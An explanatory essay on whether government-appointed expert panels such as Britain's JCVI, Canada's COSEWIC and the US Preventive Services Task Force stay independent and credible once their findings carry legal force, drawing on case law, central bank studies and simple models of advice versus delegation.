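# Independence and Credibility of Government-Appointed Evaluators When Their Findings Bind

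## What makes an evaluator independent and a finding binding

Governments often appoint or license experts to judge matters on the public's behalf, such as whether a vaccine is worth its price, how high the minimum wage should be, which species are dying out, or how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) model is. An evaluator is an expert or panel appointed or licensed in this way to judge facts or performance against a standard and report a finding. The decision-maker is whoever acts on that finding, usually a minister, department, legislature or court. Most evaluators only advise, but some produce findings that carry legal force. This raises the question of whether an evaluator can stay independent and keep people's trust once others must obey its findings.

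Before 1 April 2009, the United Kingdom's Secretary of State for Health could accept or reject the recommendations of the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), a panel of medical and scientific experts. In practice he had always accepted them, according to the Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009* (2009). Since then, he has had a legal duty to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the committee's recommendations take effect. The government made the change because respondents to a public consultation wanted an enforceable right to recommended vaccines, similar to their existing right to certain drugs.

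JCVI's *Code of Practice* (2013) limits the duty to recommendations that concern a national vaccination programme, come from the full committee, answer a question the minister has referred, and rest on an assessment that demonstrates cost-effectiveness. Vaccines for travel or for particular occupations are excluded. The minister therefore still chooses which questions can produce a binding answer. In 2007 the committee advised a booster campaign against Hib, a bacterial disease of young children, even though the campaign would prevent only an estimated 50 cases and two deaths and cost more than the usual threshold allowed. The government agreed, as Hall (2010) records in *The United Kingdom Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation*. Under the 2009 rules, the same advice would not have been binding because it did not meet the cost-effectiveness condition.

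### Degrees of legal force

Nobody has a legal duty to follow an advisory finding. A binding finding changes someone's legal duties, either immediately or if no decision-maker overrides it (lawfully rejects or replaces it). In practice, there are more than these two categories.

The least binding findings are purely advisory. Examples include JCVI's guidance on travel vaccines and the findings of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable AI models but has no regulatory powers.

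A stronger form is advice that the decision-maker must answer in public. According to the government manual page *NMWM02010*, a minister appoints the nine members of Britain's Low Pay Commission from employer, employee and independent organisations. A minister may set a different minimum wage from the one the commission recommends, but must then give Parliament written reasons. By contrast, the Cabinet Office's *Functional Review of Bodies Providing Expert Advice to Government* (2017) found that some British advisers had no way to learn why a department had ignored them.

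Some findings take effect unless somebody stops them. Under Canada's Species at Risk Act, as quoted on the Government of Canada's *Committee on the Status of Endangered Wildlife in Canada* page, the cabinet has nine months to act after it receives an assessment of a species from the expert committee (COSEWIC). It may add the species to the protected list, decline to add it, or send the assessment back, and the minister must publish reasons for either of the last two. If the cabinet does none of these within that time, the minister must amend the list as COSEWIC proposed.

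Inaction therefore favours the evaluator on paper, but only once the nine-month period starts. A witness told a parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that it starts only when the environment minister passes the assessment to cabinet. Some marine species assessed in 2006–07, including cusk and the American eel, had still not reached that stage. The campaign group Nature Canada called this delay a loophole and described a private member's bill that would have started the period on receipt of the assessment committee's advice. The Government of Canada now aims for a final decision within 24 months of the minister receiving the assessment.

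Another law may also attach consequences to a finding. Under California's Proposition 65, businesses must warn people about exposure to chemicals on a state list. The state adds to that list any chemical that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, identifies as a carcinogen. An IARC classification therefore changes what companies in California have to do, even though IARC gives the state no instructions.

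In the most binding arrangement, the evaluator itself issues the order. A familiar example is a tribunal, which finds the facts, applies the law and decides. Mabbett, in *How "independence" drives governance and form choices*, adds that New Zealand legislation puts decisions on pharmaceuticals and road projects outside ministers' control, and suggests that ministers may welcome this because it spares them from being lobbied on controversial matters.

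### Three routes to binding force

The way a finding becomes binding matters, as does how tightly it binds. The most direct route is a statute that gives the evaluator power. The Canadian Act does this in a qualified way, creating the expert committee and making its assessment the default. Legislators who take this route have an opportunity to consider the evaluator's protections and powers together.

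Alternatively, a separate rule may make binding the findings that an evaluator was already producing. JCVI's founding order of 1981 set it up only to advise, and the duty of 2009 came from regulations under a different Act. The Department of Health modelled that duty on the position of the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth their cost. Ministerial directions obliged local health bodies to fund the drugs NICE recommended. American law similarly ties insurance coverage to the ratings of the US Preventive Services Task Force. An evaluator's findings can therefore gain legal force without the evaluator asking for it, and under safeguards that were not designed for binding findings.

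When California moved to list the weedkiller glyphosate, its maker, Monsanto, argued that automatic listing handed law-making power to an "unelected, undemocratic" body, the National Law Review reported. The California Court of Appeal rejected the claim of unlawful delegation, according to Justia's summary of *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment*. Voters had made the policy choice themselves when they passed Proposition 65. The National Law Review's *California court upholds Labor Code listing mechanism* reports that the court noted they did so partly because they felt state agencies had failed to protect them.

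The remaining route is absorption, in which the evaluator is moved into the deciding department or created there, and the department issues the finding as its own decision. In New Zealand, for example, officials inside a department judge who qualifies for welfare benefits, and Mabbett notes that legislation bars ministers from influencing the result. Moving an evaluator into a department does not by itself make its findings binding. In 2013 the British government turned JCVI from an arm's-length public body into an expert committee of the health department. Its qualifying recommendations still bound the minister, but only because the 2009 regulations stayed in force, and its other findings remained advice.

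### The components of independence

There is no standard definition of an independent evaluator. The Congressional Research Service's *Independent Evaluators of Federal Programs* (2010) found only general understandings of the term in American government, and warned that being inside or outside the organisation under review does not by itself determine whether an evaluator is independent. It is more useful to ask who could put pressure on the evaluator, and at what point. Six questions recur: who appoints the members, who can remove them and on what grounds, who controls the funding, whether the evaluator can get the evidence it needs, who chooses the method, and who decides what the public sees.

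The table applies them to the British and Canadian committees. The British entries draw on JCVI and Hall, and the Canadian entries draw on the Government of Canada.

| Component | JCVI (vaccines, UK, 2010–2013) | COSEWIC (wildlife, Canada) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Minister appoints chair and members after open competition | Minister appoints members after consulting a conservation council and experts |
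| Removal | A health department agency may end an appointment for unmet obligations or unfit conduct; terms usually last up to three years | Renewable terms of up to four years; the sections creating the committee give no grounds for removal |
| Money | No budget; agency officials provide the secretariat; members receive expenses only | Minister sets any pay and supplies the staff he or she considers necessary |
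| Access to evidence | Manufacturers submit written data, often unpublished; the committee does not learn the price the government pays | Committee commissions reports on species or receives them from applicants |
| Control of method | Committee uses NICE's method for judging cost-effectiveness | Committee develops its own criteria and decides when to assess each species |
| Freedom to publish | Agendas and minutes go online; meetings are closed | Every assessment goes into a public registry with reasons |

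Neither committee is independent in every respect. A Canadian minister who dislikes COSEWIC's work can let a member's term lapse or understaff the committee, but cannot lawfully keep a finished assessment out of the registry. COSEWIC leaves political, social and economic factors out of its assessments, and the government weighs those afterwards. JCVI does consider cost, because cost-effectiveness is one of the conditions for its recommendations to have legal force.

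In 2010, Hall reported, an independent Appointments Commission selected JCVI's members, who then chose a chair from among themselves. By 2013 the minister appointed both the members and the chair. Parliament had meanwhile repealed the statutory provisions on the committee's membership and procedures, leaving a code of practice that, as JCVI acknowledges in its opening pages, has no legal force. So within about four years the committee gained binding power and lost much of its formal protection. The new power did not cause that loss, since the reorganisation followed a government-wide review of public bodies. But nobody seems to have treated the new power as a reason to strengthen the safeguards.

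### Formal and practical independence

Most of the protections in the table concern formal independence, which covers terms of office, grounds for removal, budget and the right to publish, where the law secures them. Practical independence is how far an evaluator actually reaches and publishes its findings free of pressure. A panel may yield to pressure despite strong legal protection, or resist it without any.

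The Evaluation Cooperation Group, which brings together the heads of the evaluation offices at international lenders such as the World Bank, sorts its criteria for independence under four headings: organisational independence, behavioural independence, protection from outside interference, and avoidance of conflicts of interest. An outsider can check much of this against documents, including whether the unit reports to the governing board or to the managers whose work it judges, whether it has its own budget line, and whether a written procedure protects its head from dismissal by those managers.

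The behavioural criteria concern the unit's record: whether it has issued reports that invite public scrutiny, criticised the results of its organisation's programmes, and proposed higher standards than those in use. They are a better guide to practical independence than any statute, but they underrate an evaluator that has little to criticise and overrate one that criticises for show.

In *The Logic of Evaluation Independence and Its Relevance to International Financial Institutions*, Picciotto argues that evaluators do not last long where candour endangers their careers, so personal courage needs institutional protection. He also argues against equating independence with distance, because an outside evaluator may depend on fees from the managers under review, while an inside evaluator who answers to the governing board can be safe from those managers and know the work better.

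The political scientists Hanretty and Koop, whose work Mabbett summarises, found that an agency's independence in practice, as distinct from its independence in law, is associated with its age, its networks with other agencies, and the number of political actors who must agree to any change. A drafter cannot write any of these into a founding statute. Mabbett uses the phrase "earned independence" for New Zealand's Ombudsman, an officer of Parliament who hears complaints about government. The Ombudsman's public standing brought the office wider powers and more money over the decades.

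The Cabinet Office concluded that no administrative classification can guarantee independence. Its reviewers found no evidence that sitting inside a department in itself stopped British expert committees from acting independently, and the chairs and departments they consulted largely agreed. These findings deserve some weight, but not much, because departments and the chairs who work with them have reasons to call the relationship healthy, the reviewers did not examine individual bodies in detail, and their team's mission was to simplify the system of public bodies. The reviewers also accepted that arm's-length status could still be necessary for its symbolic value when an evaluator scrutinises specific decisions of its own department and Parliament or others may rely on the result.

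### Credibility

Symbolic value depends on credibility, which is the willingness of those affected, and of outside experts, to believe a finding because of who made it and how. Picciotto borrows a distinction from the accounting profession between independence of mind, which means judging without improper influence, and independence in appearance, which means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to suspect such influence. Credibility depends heavily on appearance because outsiders cannot inspect an evaluator's state of mind.

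JCVI shows that a panel can guard its independence carefully and still be distrusted. Its rules require members with a personal stake in the product under discussion to leave the room, and it has refused to let manufacturers attend its meetings. Some of the public and the news media nonetheless thought the industry had too much influence over it. Hall traces this suspicion to the committee's published register of interests, which was meant to reassure people but lists members' research funding from companies. Manufacturers, by contrast, complained that they had too little access. Hall gives the committee's side, including its view that the criticism was unfair, and complaints from both directions do not prove that the committee had the right relationship with industry.

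An evaluator can also be trusted without formal independence. Since 2013 a minister has chosen JCVI's members and the committee has had no money of its own, yet ministers still rely on it. In *Advice accepted on autumn 2026 COVID-19 vaccination programme*, the government cited the committee's expert advice in deciding who would be eligible. A minister's trust is weaker evidence than a patient's, but ministers were accepting the committee's advice before both the legal duty and the reorganisation, so its long record seems a likelier explanation than any formal safeguard.

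Credibility also varies with the audience. Monsanto objected to IARC's distance from California's government, but that distance may have been part of IARC's appeal to voters who felt let down by their own agencies. Such differences matter more when a finding binds, because people who doubt it cannot simply ignore it; they have to sue, lobby for an override, or try to change the evaluator. Studies of real boards, panels and tribunals need to test whether practical independence and credibility fall once findings bind. Where they do, the studies also need to test whether the cause is the legal force or an existing weakness in appointment, removal, money, evidence, method or publication.

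## The argument that binding power undermines an evaluator, and the argument against it

The case against giving an evaluator binding power rests on four claims, each of which depends on the one before it:

1. Legal force raises the stakes for anyone who loses by a finding, because they can no longer persuade a decision-maker to disregard it.
2. The losers therefore try to control the evaluator itself: who sits on it, who pays for it, which method it uses and what it publishes.
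3. Safeguards that were adequate for an adviser fail under this pressure.
4. Evaluators see the pressure coming, and soften or narrow their findings to avoid it.

If all four claims hold, binding power costs an evaluator its practical independence, and it loses credibility as well once outsiders notice.

### Higher stakes and attempts at control

Whether binding power raises the stakes depends on what would have happened without it. British ministers had always accepted JCVI's recommendations before 2009, so the new duty to accept them can have changed little for a manufacturer hoping to supply the national programme. Legal force more reliably changes where the pressure goes. Opponents of a finding can lobby a minister who is free to reject it, but if the minister has to accept it, they can only lobby the evaluator or go to court. Binding power may therefore redirect pressure more than it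 increases it, although a part-time expert panel is probably less able to withstand lobbying than a minister who deals with it every day.

Most parties that lose from an evaluator's findings also lack the power to control the evaluator. A drug company cannot dismiss a member of a vaccine committee, but a government often can. The argument that binding power undermines an evaluator is therefore most persuasive where the government itself loses from the findings, as when the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body until the body could no longer hear cases. Companies have similar power only where they choose or pay the evaluator, as bond issuers do with credit rating agencies.

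The best statistical evidence on this point comes from central banks. They are bodies of government-appointed experts whose decisions bind, although they are not strictly evaluators because they set interest rates rather than report findings. Many countries have also rewritten their central banks' legal protections since the 1980s. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) collected data on 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They rated each governor's independence from the government at the time of appointment, using the governor's career, family and ideological ties, international press coverage, and a survey of academic economists in each country.

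Once a central bank had gained the power to set monetary policy, laws that strengthened its independence by protecting the governor's appointment and tenure went together with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues favour the explanation that politicians who can no longer direct the bank, and cannot easily repeal the law, try to keep their influence by choosing an ally to run it. The pattern was weaker in countries that were joining the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where a government had to satisfy outsiders.

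This fits the claim that governments respond to binding power by controlling who is appointed, but does not prove it. Policy independence usually came with other reforms, such as greater transparency, and the study cannot separate their effects. Governments may also have reformed their central banks during economic troubles that affected their choice of governor. To address this, the study used reforms in neighbouring countries to predict each country's own reforms. It again found no link between stronger laws and more independent governors, but a regional economic shock could still distort the result.

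Evaluators without binding power also face plenty of interference. Picciotto lists four ways an organisation can make an evaluation harmless: restricting information so that the report cannot be critical, steering the work programme away from anything new, delaying the results until after the decision, and encouraging evaluators to focus on trivial matters. None of these depends on the findings being binding. An organisation may interfere simply to avoid embarrassment, so the effect of binding power has to be measured against the interference that advisory evaluators already face.

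### Whether the safeguards hold

Central banks also show that a statute may give little protection. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries on 16 features, including the length of the governor's term and the grounds for dismissal. It then compared these scores with how often governors changed.

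In Argentina the central bank governor's legal term was four years, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989 the average governor lasted about a year. Argentina was an extreme case, but the law was a poor guide to how long governors served in other countries too. The legal term of office, together with the decade, explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover between countries. Industrial and developing countries had almost the same median score for legal independence in the 1980s, although governors in developing countries changed far more often.

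In developing countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often, but it had no clear relationship with legal independence. In industrial countries, inflation was lower where legal independence was greater, while turnover was low everywhere and so was not informative. Cukierman and colleagues warn that low turnover does not always indicate independence, because a governor who does what the government wants may stay for a long time. They suspect this happened in some countries with exceptionally low turnover, including Iceland and the United Kingdom.

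These results support the claim that formal safeguards can fail under pressure, but they do not show that safeguards always fail. The law seems to have mattered in industrial countries, and commitments to the EU or the IMF seem to have restrained governments elsewhere. A legislature can also strengthen an evaluator's protections when it makes the findings binding. The claim therefore applies best to evaluators like JCVI, whose findings gained legal force through a separate rule while it kept the safeguards of an adviser.

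### Softened findings

Evidence that evaluators soften their findings in anticipation of pressure is hard to find, because a report toned down before publication looks much like one that was mild from the start. Research on central banks offers some hints. Ioannidou and colleagues cite research showing that central bankers hope for further public office, respond to political pressure and avoid reporting losses. Each would give an official reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions, though only the last concerns what officials report.

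Caution can also be a sign of good work, so a narrower finding is not in itself evidence of fear. An adviser can speculate because somebody else will check the advice before acting on it, but an evaluator whose finding takes effect directly has good reason to demand stronger evidence and to answer only the question put to it, as courts do. Comparing a single evaluator's binding and non-binding findings on evidence of similar strength would reveal more. JCVI produces both kinds, but the comparison would be imperfect because the minister chooses which questions can lead to a binding answer.

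Cukierman and colleagues suggest that a central bank governor who has presided over stable prices for years can build a reputation strong enough to withstand considerable pressure, since a government that values financial stability will hesitate to attack that governor. If the same is true of evaluators, binding power is most dangerous for new bodies and those whose members serve short terms.

### The case for binding power

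People who favour binding findings argue that an expert who expects the department to disregard a report has little reason to investigate thoroughly, and that a department that expects poor reports has little reason to read them. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes this problem formally. When an expert only advises, one possible outcome is that the expert gathers no information and makes a random recommendation, which the decision-maker ignores. Neither can do better by changing their behaviour alone. This outcome disappears when the expert makes the decision, because the expert then bears the consequences of a bad choice.

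In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision), which often comes from being better informed. They argued that a superior who gives up formal authority encourages the subordinate to gather information, because the subordinate's decision can no longer be overruled. The superior, however, loses control when the two disagree. JCVI's record before 2009 suggests that an adviser whom ministers reliably follow may not need formal authority as an incentive to gather information.

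Another argument for binding findings is that companies and departments withhold evidence from bodies without power. This supports them only partly, because a law can let an evaluator demand documents and still leave its conclusions advisory. Binding findings can also either encourage or discourage disclosure. A company that needs a favourable finding before it can sell a product has good reason to hand over its data, and its silence will look suspicious, but if the finding can only bring new restrictions, the company does better to say as little as possible. Picciotto observes that deeply adversarial evaluators lose access to the informal knowledge of the people they evaluate, and the power to impose penalties could easily make an evaluator more adversarial.

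The most important argument for binding power is that it can make a government's promises credible. Suppose a government promises low inflation. If workers and businesses believe it, they agree to modest rises in wages and prices. The government then has a reason to break its promise, because a burst of unexpected inflation can raise output before an election. Workers and businesses can foresee this, so they do not believe the promise, and the country ends up with high inflation and no gain in output. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem, because the best policy to announce is not the one the government will later want to follow. A government can avoid this problem by giving the decision to someone who does not share its temptation, such as a central banker who cares more about stable prices than the government does.

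From the 1990s the political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied this reasoning to regulators. He argued that a delegate who only follows ministers' instructions cannot make their promises more believable, so the delegate must be free to disagree with them. Many evaluators work in areas where ministers face a similar temptation to break their promises. A health minister may sincerely promise to fund every vaccine that is worth its price and then want to save the money in a bad year. The members of the British public who asked for an enforceable right to recommended vaccines wanted protection against such a reversal.

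On this view, an evaluator needs both binding power and independence. Without legal force it cannot stop a government from breaking its promise, and if it has that force but takes orders from the government, it will help to break the promise. Investors seem to reason similarly about central banks. Ioannidou and colleagues found that returns on government bonds rose slightly, by about 0.12% over 11 days, when a government announced a noticeably more independent governor. The effect was larger in countries without an inflation target or membership of the euro, where more depended on the governor's judgement.

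However, a government can usually take back the power it has given away. Cukierman and colleagues open their article with a children's story in which Frog puts cookies in a box to stop himself and Toad from eating them, and Toad points out that they can open the box. The strength of the commitment depends on how much reversing it would hurt the government politically. Where repeal would be politically damaging, a government may try to influence the evaluator through appointments instead, which is the problem raised by the argument against binding power. Both arguments start from the premise that governments are tempted to interfere. They differ on whether legal protection, reputation and outside scrutiny can deter them.

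### Advice and delegation compared

Economists have used simple models to ask when a decision-maker should let a biased expert decide instead of asking for advice. Suppose a minister has to choose the size of a vaccination programme, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everyone). The best size from the minister's point of view, called the truth in the model, is equally likely to be anywhere in this range, and only the expert knows it. The expert wants a programme larger than the truth by a fixed amount *b*, the expert's bias. The minister knows *b*. The minister's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen size and the truth, so large mistakes count for much more than small ones.

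If the minister delegates the decision, the expert always chooses a programme that is too large by the expert's bias, *b*, and the loss is *b*². With a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.010.

Advice conveys less than the expert knows. If the minister believed precise reports, the expert would exaggerate them, so the minister cannot take them at face value. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the expert will in effect reveal only which of several intervals contains the truth. With a bias of 0.1, the expert can credibly report only that the truth is below 0.3 or above it. The minister then picks the middle of that interval, 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who knows that the truth is exactly 0.3 wants a programme of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by lying.

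Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the general formula. The number of intervals, *N*, is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, and the expected loss from advice is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

With a bias of 0.1, *N* is 2 and the loss is about 0.031, three times the loss from delegation. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the expert can no longer tell the minister anything useful.

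The table uses formulas from Jain and Roy to compare several arrangements at two levels of bias. The mediator is an ideal neutral intermediary who hears the expert in private and then makes a recommendation, which the minister may reject. The ceiling is a limit, set in advance, on how large a programme the expert may choose.

| Arrangement | Loss when bias is 0.1 | Loss when bias is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
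| Minister ignores the expert | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Expert advises | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| Expert advises through a mediator | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| Expert decides | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Expert decides, up to a ceiling | 0.009 | 0.029 |

Delegation beats advice in both columns, and in this model it does so at every level of bias where advice is of any use. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly concluded, under broader assumptions, that decision-makers should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large compared with their own uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto over the expert's choice usually leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A ceiling, unlike a veto, is set beforehand and cannot be used to reject an individual choice. The cost-effectiveness condition on JCVI's binding recommendations is closer to a ceiling, while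 the Canadian cabinet's right to decline to list a species is closer to a veto.

All of these comparisons hold the bias fixed. If the argument against binding power is right, delegation itself increases the bias because it attracts people who want to control the evaluator. We can use the formulas to calculate how large that increase would have to be for advice to work better, though this is simple arithmetic and not a result from any of these papers. With a bias of 0.1, the minister's expected loss from taking advice is about 0.031. Under delegation, the expected loss is the square of the bias, so it reaches the same level at a bias of about 0.176. If binding power raised the bias above that, the minister would have done better to keep the expert as an adviser. With a ceiling adjusted to the new bias, the threshold would be about 0.206.

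If an evaluator starts with little bias, its bias can grow more before advice becomes the better choice. Binding power would have to multiply an initial bias of 0.05 by about two and a half to reach that point, while an initial bias of 0.2 would have to grow by less than a quarter. Under these assumptions, giving legal force to the findings of an evaluator that already leans heavily one way is riskier, even though delegating to it would bring a larger gain if its bias stayed the same.

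The numbers illustrate the trade-off and should not be applied to any real body. Nobody has measured the bias of a vaccine committee on this scale. The model also assumes that the minister knows how biased the expert is, whereas an outside interest that captures an evaluator will try to hide the bias. It treats the minister's preference as the correct standard, which rules out the problem central to the commitment argument, that a government may later want to break a sensible promise. The model also leaves out the public, so it cannot show whether the people affected by a decision would believe the expert.

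Other omissions from the model make advice look worse than it often is. The expert speaks once and offers nothing the minister can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists also study the opposite case, where an expert can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Real evaluators, which often publish data and minutes, fall somewhere between the two. Many also advise the same department for decades. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds that repeated dealings can sustain truthful advice if the decision-maker moves part of the way towards what the expert wants, by no more than half the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the loss would then be at most 0.0025, well below the loss from delegation. JCVI and British ministers may have worked together in roughly this way before 2009.

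Yet the model also favors advice in one respect, because its formula assumes the most informative outcome possible. Jain and Roy acknowledge that the expert and the decision-maker could instead reach an outcome in which advice conveys nothing.

### What case histories can test

The model cannot establish whether binding power actually increases bias, or by how much. That requires evidence from the history of real evaluators, where the best-known cases tend to be failures. When a government dismisses a panel or paralyses a tribunal, journalists and scholars write about it, but they have little reason to study a committee whose binding findings take effect every year without a dispute. Famous cases will therefore exaggerate how often binding power leads to trouble. Some failures stay hidden too, because an evaluator that quietly gives in causes no dispute.

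Evaluators with binding power also differ from advisory ones in other ways that affect the outcome. A government may give a body legal force because people already trust it, and binding power will then seem harmless. It may also do so because a dispute has become too bitter for ministers to settle, and the evaluator will then face more hostility than an adviser working on a calmer subject. A simple comparison of binding and advisory bodies would not separate these differences from the effect of legal force.

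Comparing a single evaluator before and after its findings become binding avoids part of this problem, but other changes often happen around the same time, as JCVI's reorganisation did. Researchers can then mistake the effect of one change for that of another.

Case histories are more useful for tracing how a particular evaluator came under pressure, including who applied it, whether it began before or after the findings became binding, and whether it came through appointments, money, method or publication. A single well-documented case can also disprove a sweeping claim, such as that binding power always destroys independence. But even many cases cannot show how often binding power does harm unless they include cases in which nothing went wrong.

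## Appointment and removal: American panels on preventive care and vaccines

Two panels of outside medical experts largely decide which preventive care American health insurers must pay for. The US Preventive Services Task Force rates screening tests, counselling and preventive drugs, and the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines. Both sit inside the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Since 2025 the Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has removed members of both and chosen new ones. By then the law had required private insurers to follow the panels for about 15 years, so that requirement alone cannot explain the timing of the interference.

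### The Preventive Services Task Force

HHS created the Task Force in 1984 to give advice, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025). Congress wrote it into law in 1999, placing it within an HHS agency that supports health care research. Its 16 members are unpaid and serve staggered four-year terms. For each topic, they review the research, draft a recommendation, take public comments and vote on a grade. An A means high certainty of a substantial net benefit, and a B means at least moderate certainty of a moderate one. Services with little or no net benefit get a C or a D, and an I means the evidence is insufficient.

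These grades were only advice until the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which made most private insurers cover any service graded A or B at no cost to the patient. More than 40 services now have one of those grades, including breast cancer screening, statins for people at risk of heart disease, and nicotine patches. The Secretary sets a delay of at least a year between a new grade and the date when insurers must comply.

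The same Act described the Task Force as "independent" and required that its members and their recommendations be free of political pressure "to the extent practicable". Congress therefore considered how to protect the panel when it gave the ratings legal force, which the British government seems not to have done for JCVI. But the Act set no grounds for removing a member, and it was so unclear about who appoints members that the Supreme Court had to resolve the question.

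### Why binding ratings required a supervisor

Braidwood Management runs a health and wellness centre and insures about 70 employees. It sued the government over the coverage rules, together with several individuals and other small businesses. Their main argument concerned the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, which governs how the federal government fills its offices.

The Appointments Clause applies only to "officers", meaning people who exercise significant authority under federal law. Before 2010 the members of the Task Force were not officers, because nobody had to follow their recommendations. They became officers once insurers had to cover any service the panel graded A or B. Both sides in the case accepted this, so the constitutional question arose because the ratings had gained legal force.

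The President must nominate a principal officer, such as a cabinet secretary, and the Senate must confirm the choice. Congress may let a department head alone appoint an inferior officer, meaning one directed and supervised by a Senate-confirmed official. Kennedy's predecessor had appointed the Task Force without Senate confirmation, so its ratings were legally secure only if such an official supervised its members.

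A federal district court held that the panel's members had no superior. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that members could not be independent and free of political pressure while a politician supervised them. On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on two powers of the Secretary.

The first is removal. When a statute lets a department head appoint an officer but does not address dismissal, American courts presume the department head can dismiss the officer at will. The majority called this a powerful means of control, since people who want to keep their posts tend to obey whoever can remove them.

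The Secretary can also stop a rating from taking effect. During the delay of at least a year, he can ask the panel to withdraw a rating he dislikes, dismiss the members who refuse, and ask their replacements to rescind it. He can also act directly, because other statutes put him in charge of the Public Health Service, the part of HHS that houses the Task Force, and let him regulate coverage. He could issue a regulation under which no rating counts until he approves it. He cannot order the panel to award an A or a B, but the majority did not think he needed that power for the members to be inferior officers.

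The majority also held that the word "independent" does not protect members from removal at will, because Congress must use very clear language to give an officer that protection. It read the word mainly as a warning against undue influence from members' universities, hospitals and professional associations. Even if the word also gave members some insulation from the Secretary, the majority added, this would cover only the drafting of recommendations, which he could still review afterwards.

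Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, dissented, arguing in part that the Task Force does not belong to the Public Health Service, so the statutes putting the Secretary in charge of that service do not cover it. The majority replied that the service convenes, selects and supports the panel, and that Braidwood itself had conceded the point. But the history gives the dissenters some support. The director of the research agency chose the members until June 2023. The Secretary took over their appointment only after the government had lost in the district court, and ratified the existing members while its appeal was pending. The close supervision the majority relied on consisted of statutory powers, and the opinion gives no example of a Secretary using them to block a rating.

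Common sense also supports the appeals court's reading, because few people who read that a panel must be independent and free of political pressure would guess that a politician may dismiss its members for a rating he dislikes. The majority answered that when Congress creates an independent agency, it usually does so explicitly, with presidential nomination, Senate confirmation and stated grounds for removal, none of which the Task Force's statute contains.

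The Biden and Trump administrations both defended the Task Force, and their victory preserved free coverage for millions of patients. They won by arguing that the Secretary, a politician, could control the panel, so its ratings could lawfully bind insurers even though the Senate had not confirmed its members.

### The Secretary and the Task Force since the ruling

The panel has so far given Kennedy few occasions to block a rating. As of May 2026, it had last met in March 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RFK Jr. ousts 2 preventive services task force leads*. HHS had postponed later meetings, and a government shutdown prevented one. Five members' terms expired at the end of 2025, as Luhby (2026) reported in *RFK Jr. wants to add specialists to preventive care panel*. Work stalled on topics including screening for autism and chronic kidney disease, and the panel did not submit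 its annual report to Congress on research gaps.

This method leaves little for a court to review, because the Secretary has no new rating to reject and so does not have to explain a rejection. Older A and B ratings still bind insurers, but the list of free services slowly falls behind the research.

Kennedy blamed the panel, telling a House committee in April 2026 that it had been "lackadaisical" and had not done its job. He promised it would meet more often than the planned three times a year. His department invited cardiologists, radiologists, oncologists and other specialists to apply for seats that had mostly gone to primary care doctors. In May he removed the two vice-chairs, John Wong and Esa Davis. Becker's Hospital Review obtained documents attributing the decision to a review under new governance procedures, not to their performance, and both could apply again. Kennedy's complaint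 about slow work may have had some merit over the longer period he had in mind, but the panel could not work quickly while it was unable to meet.

Kennedy named eight new members on 17 September 2026, according to KSL's *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee*. Stein (2026), in *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members on federal task force*, reported that they included radiologists, gastroenterologists and cardiologists, and that HHS had published nothing about their possible conflicts of interest. Several had questioned the safety of COVID-19 vaccines or medical treatment for transgender people.

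The critics' main worry was that specialists recommend too many of the tests they know best, such as mammograms and colonoscopies, and give too little weight to false alarms and needless biopsies. If the critics are right, the new members will tend to award more A and B grades. Insurers would then have to pay for the extra tests, and the Secretary could prevent this only by using the blocking power that the Supreme Court described. There is no record of the new members' votes to test this prediction. But their selection shows how an appointing official can change a panel's likely findings without changing its method or legal powers.

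### The vaccine committee

ACIP advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Its votes have less legal force than the Task Force's ratings. A rating binds insurers after the delay unless the Secretary intervenes. But under a regulation that the Supreme Court cited, a vaccine recommendation has no effect on insurance until the CDC's director adopts it.

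Many laws nonetheless depend on the committee. Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* lists federal rules on private insurance, Medicaid, veterans' benefits and free vaccines for children. In some states, pharmacists may give only the vaccines the committee recommends. Private insurers' duty to cover a recommended vaccine usually starts more than a year after the recommendation. According to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*, a recommendation in December 2026 would bind calendar-year insurance plans from January 2028, and one made a month later would bind them only from January 2029. For COVID-19 vaccines, the delay is 15 days.

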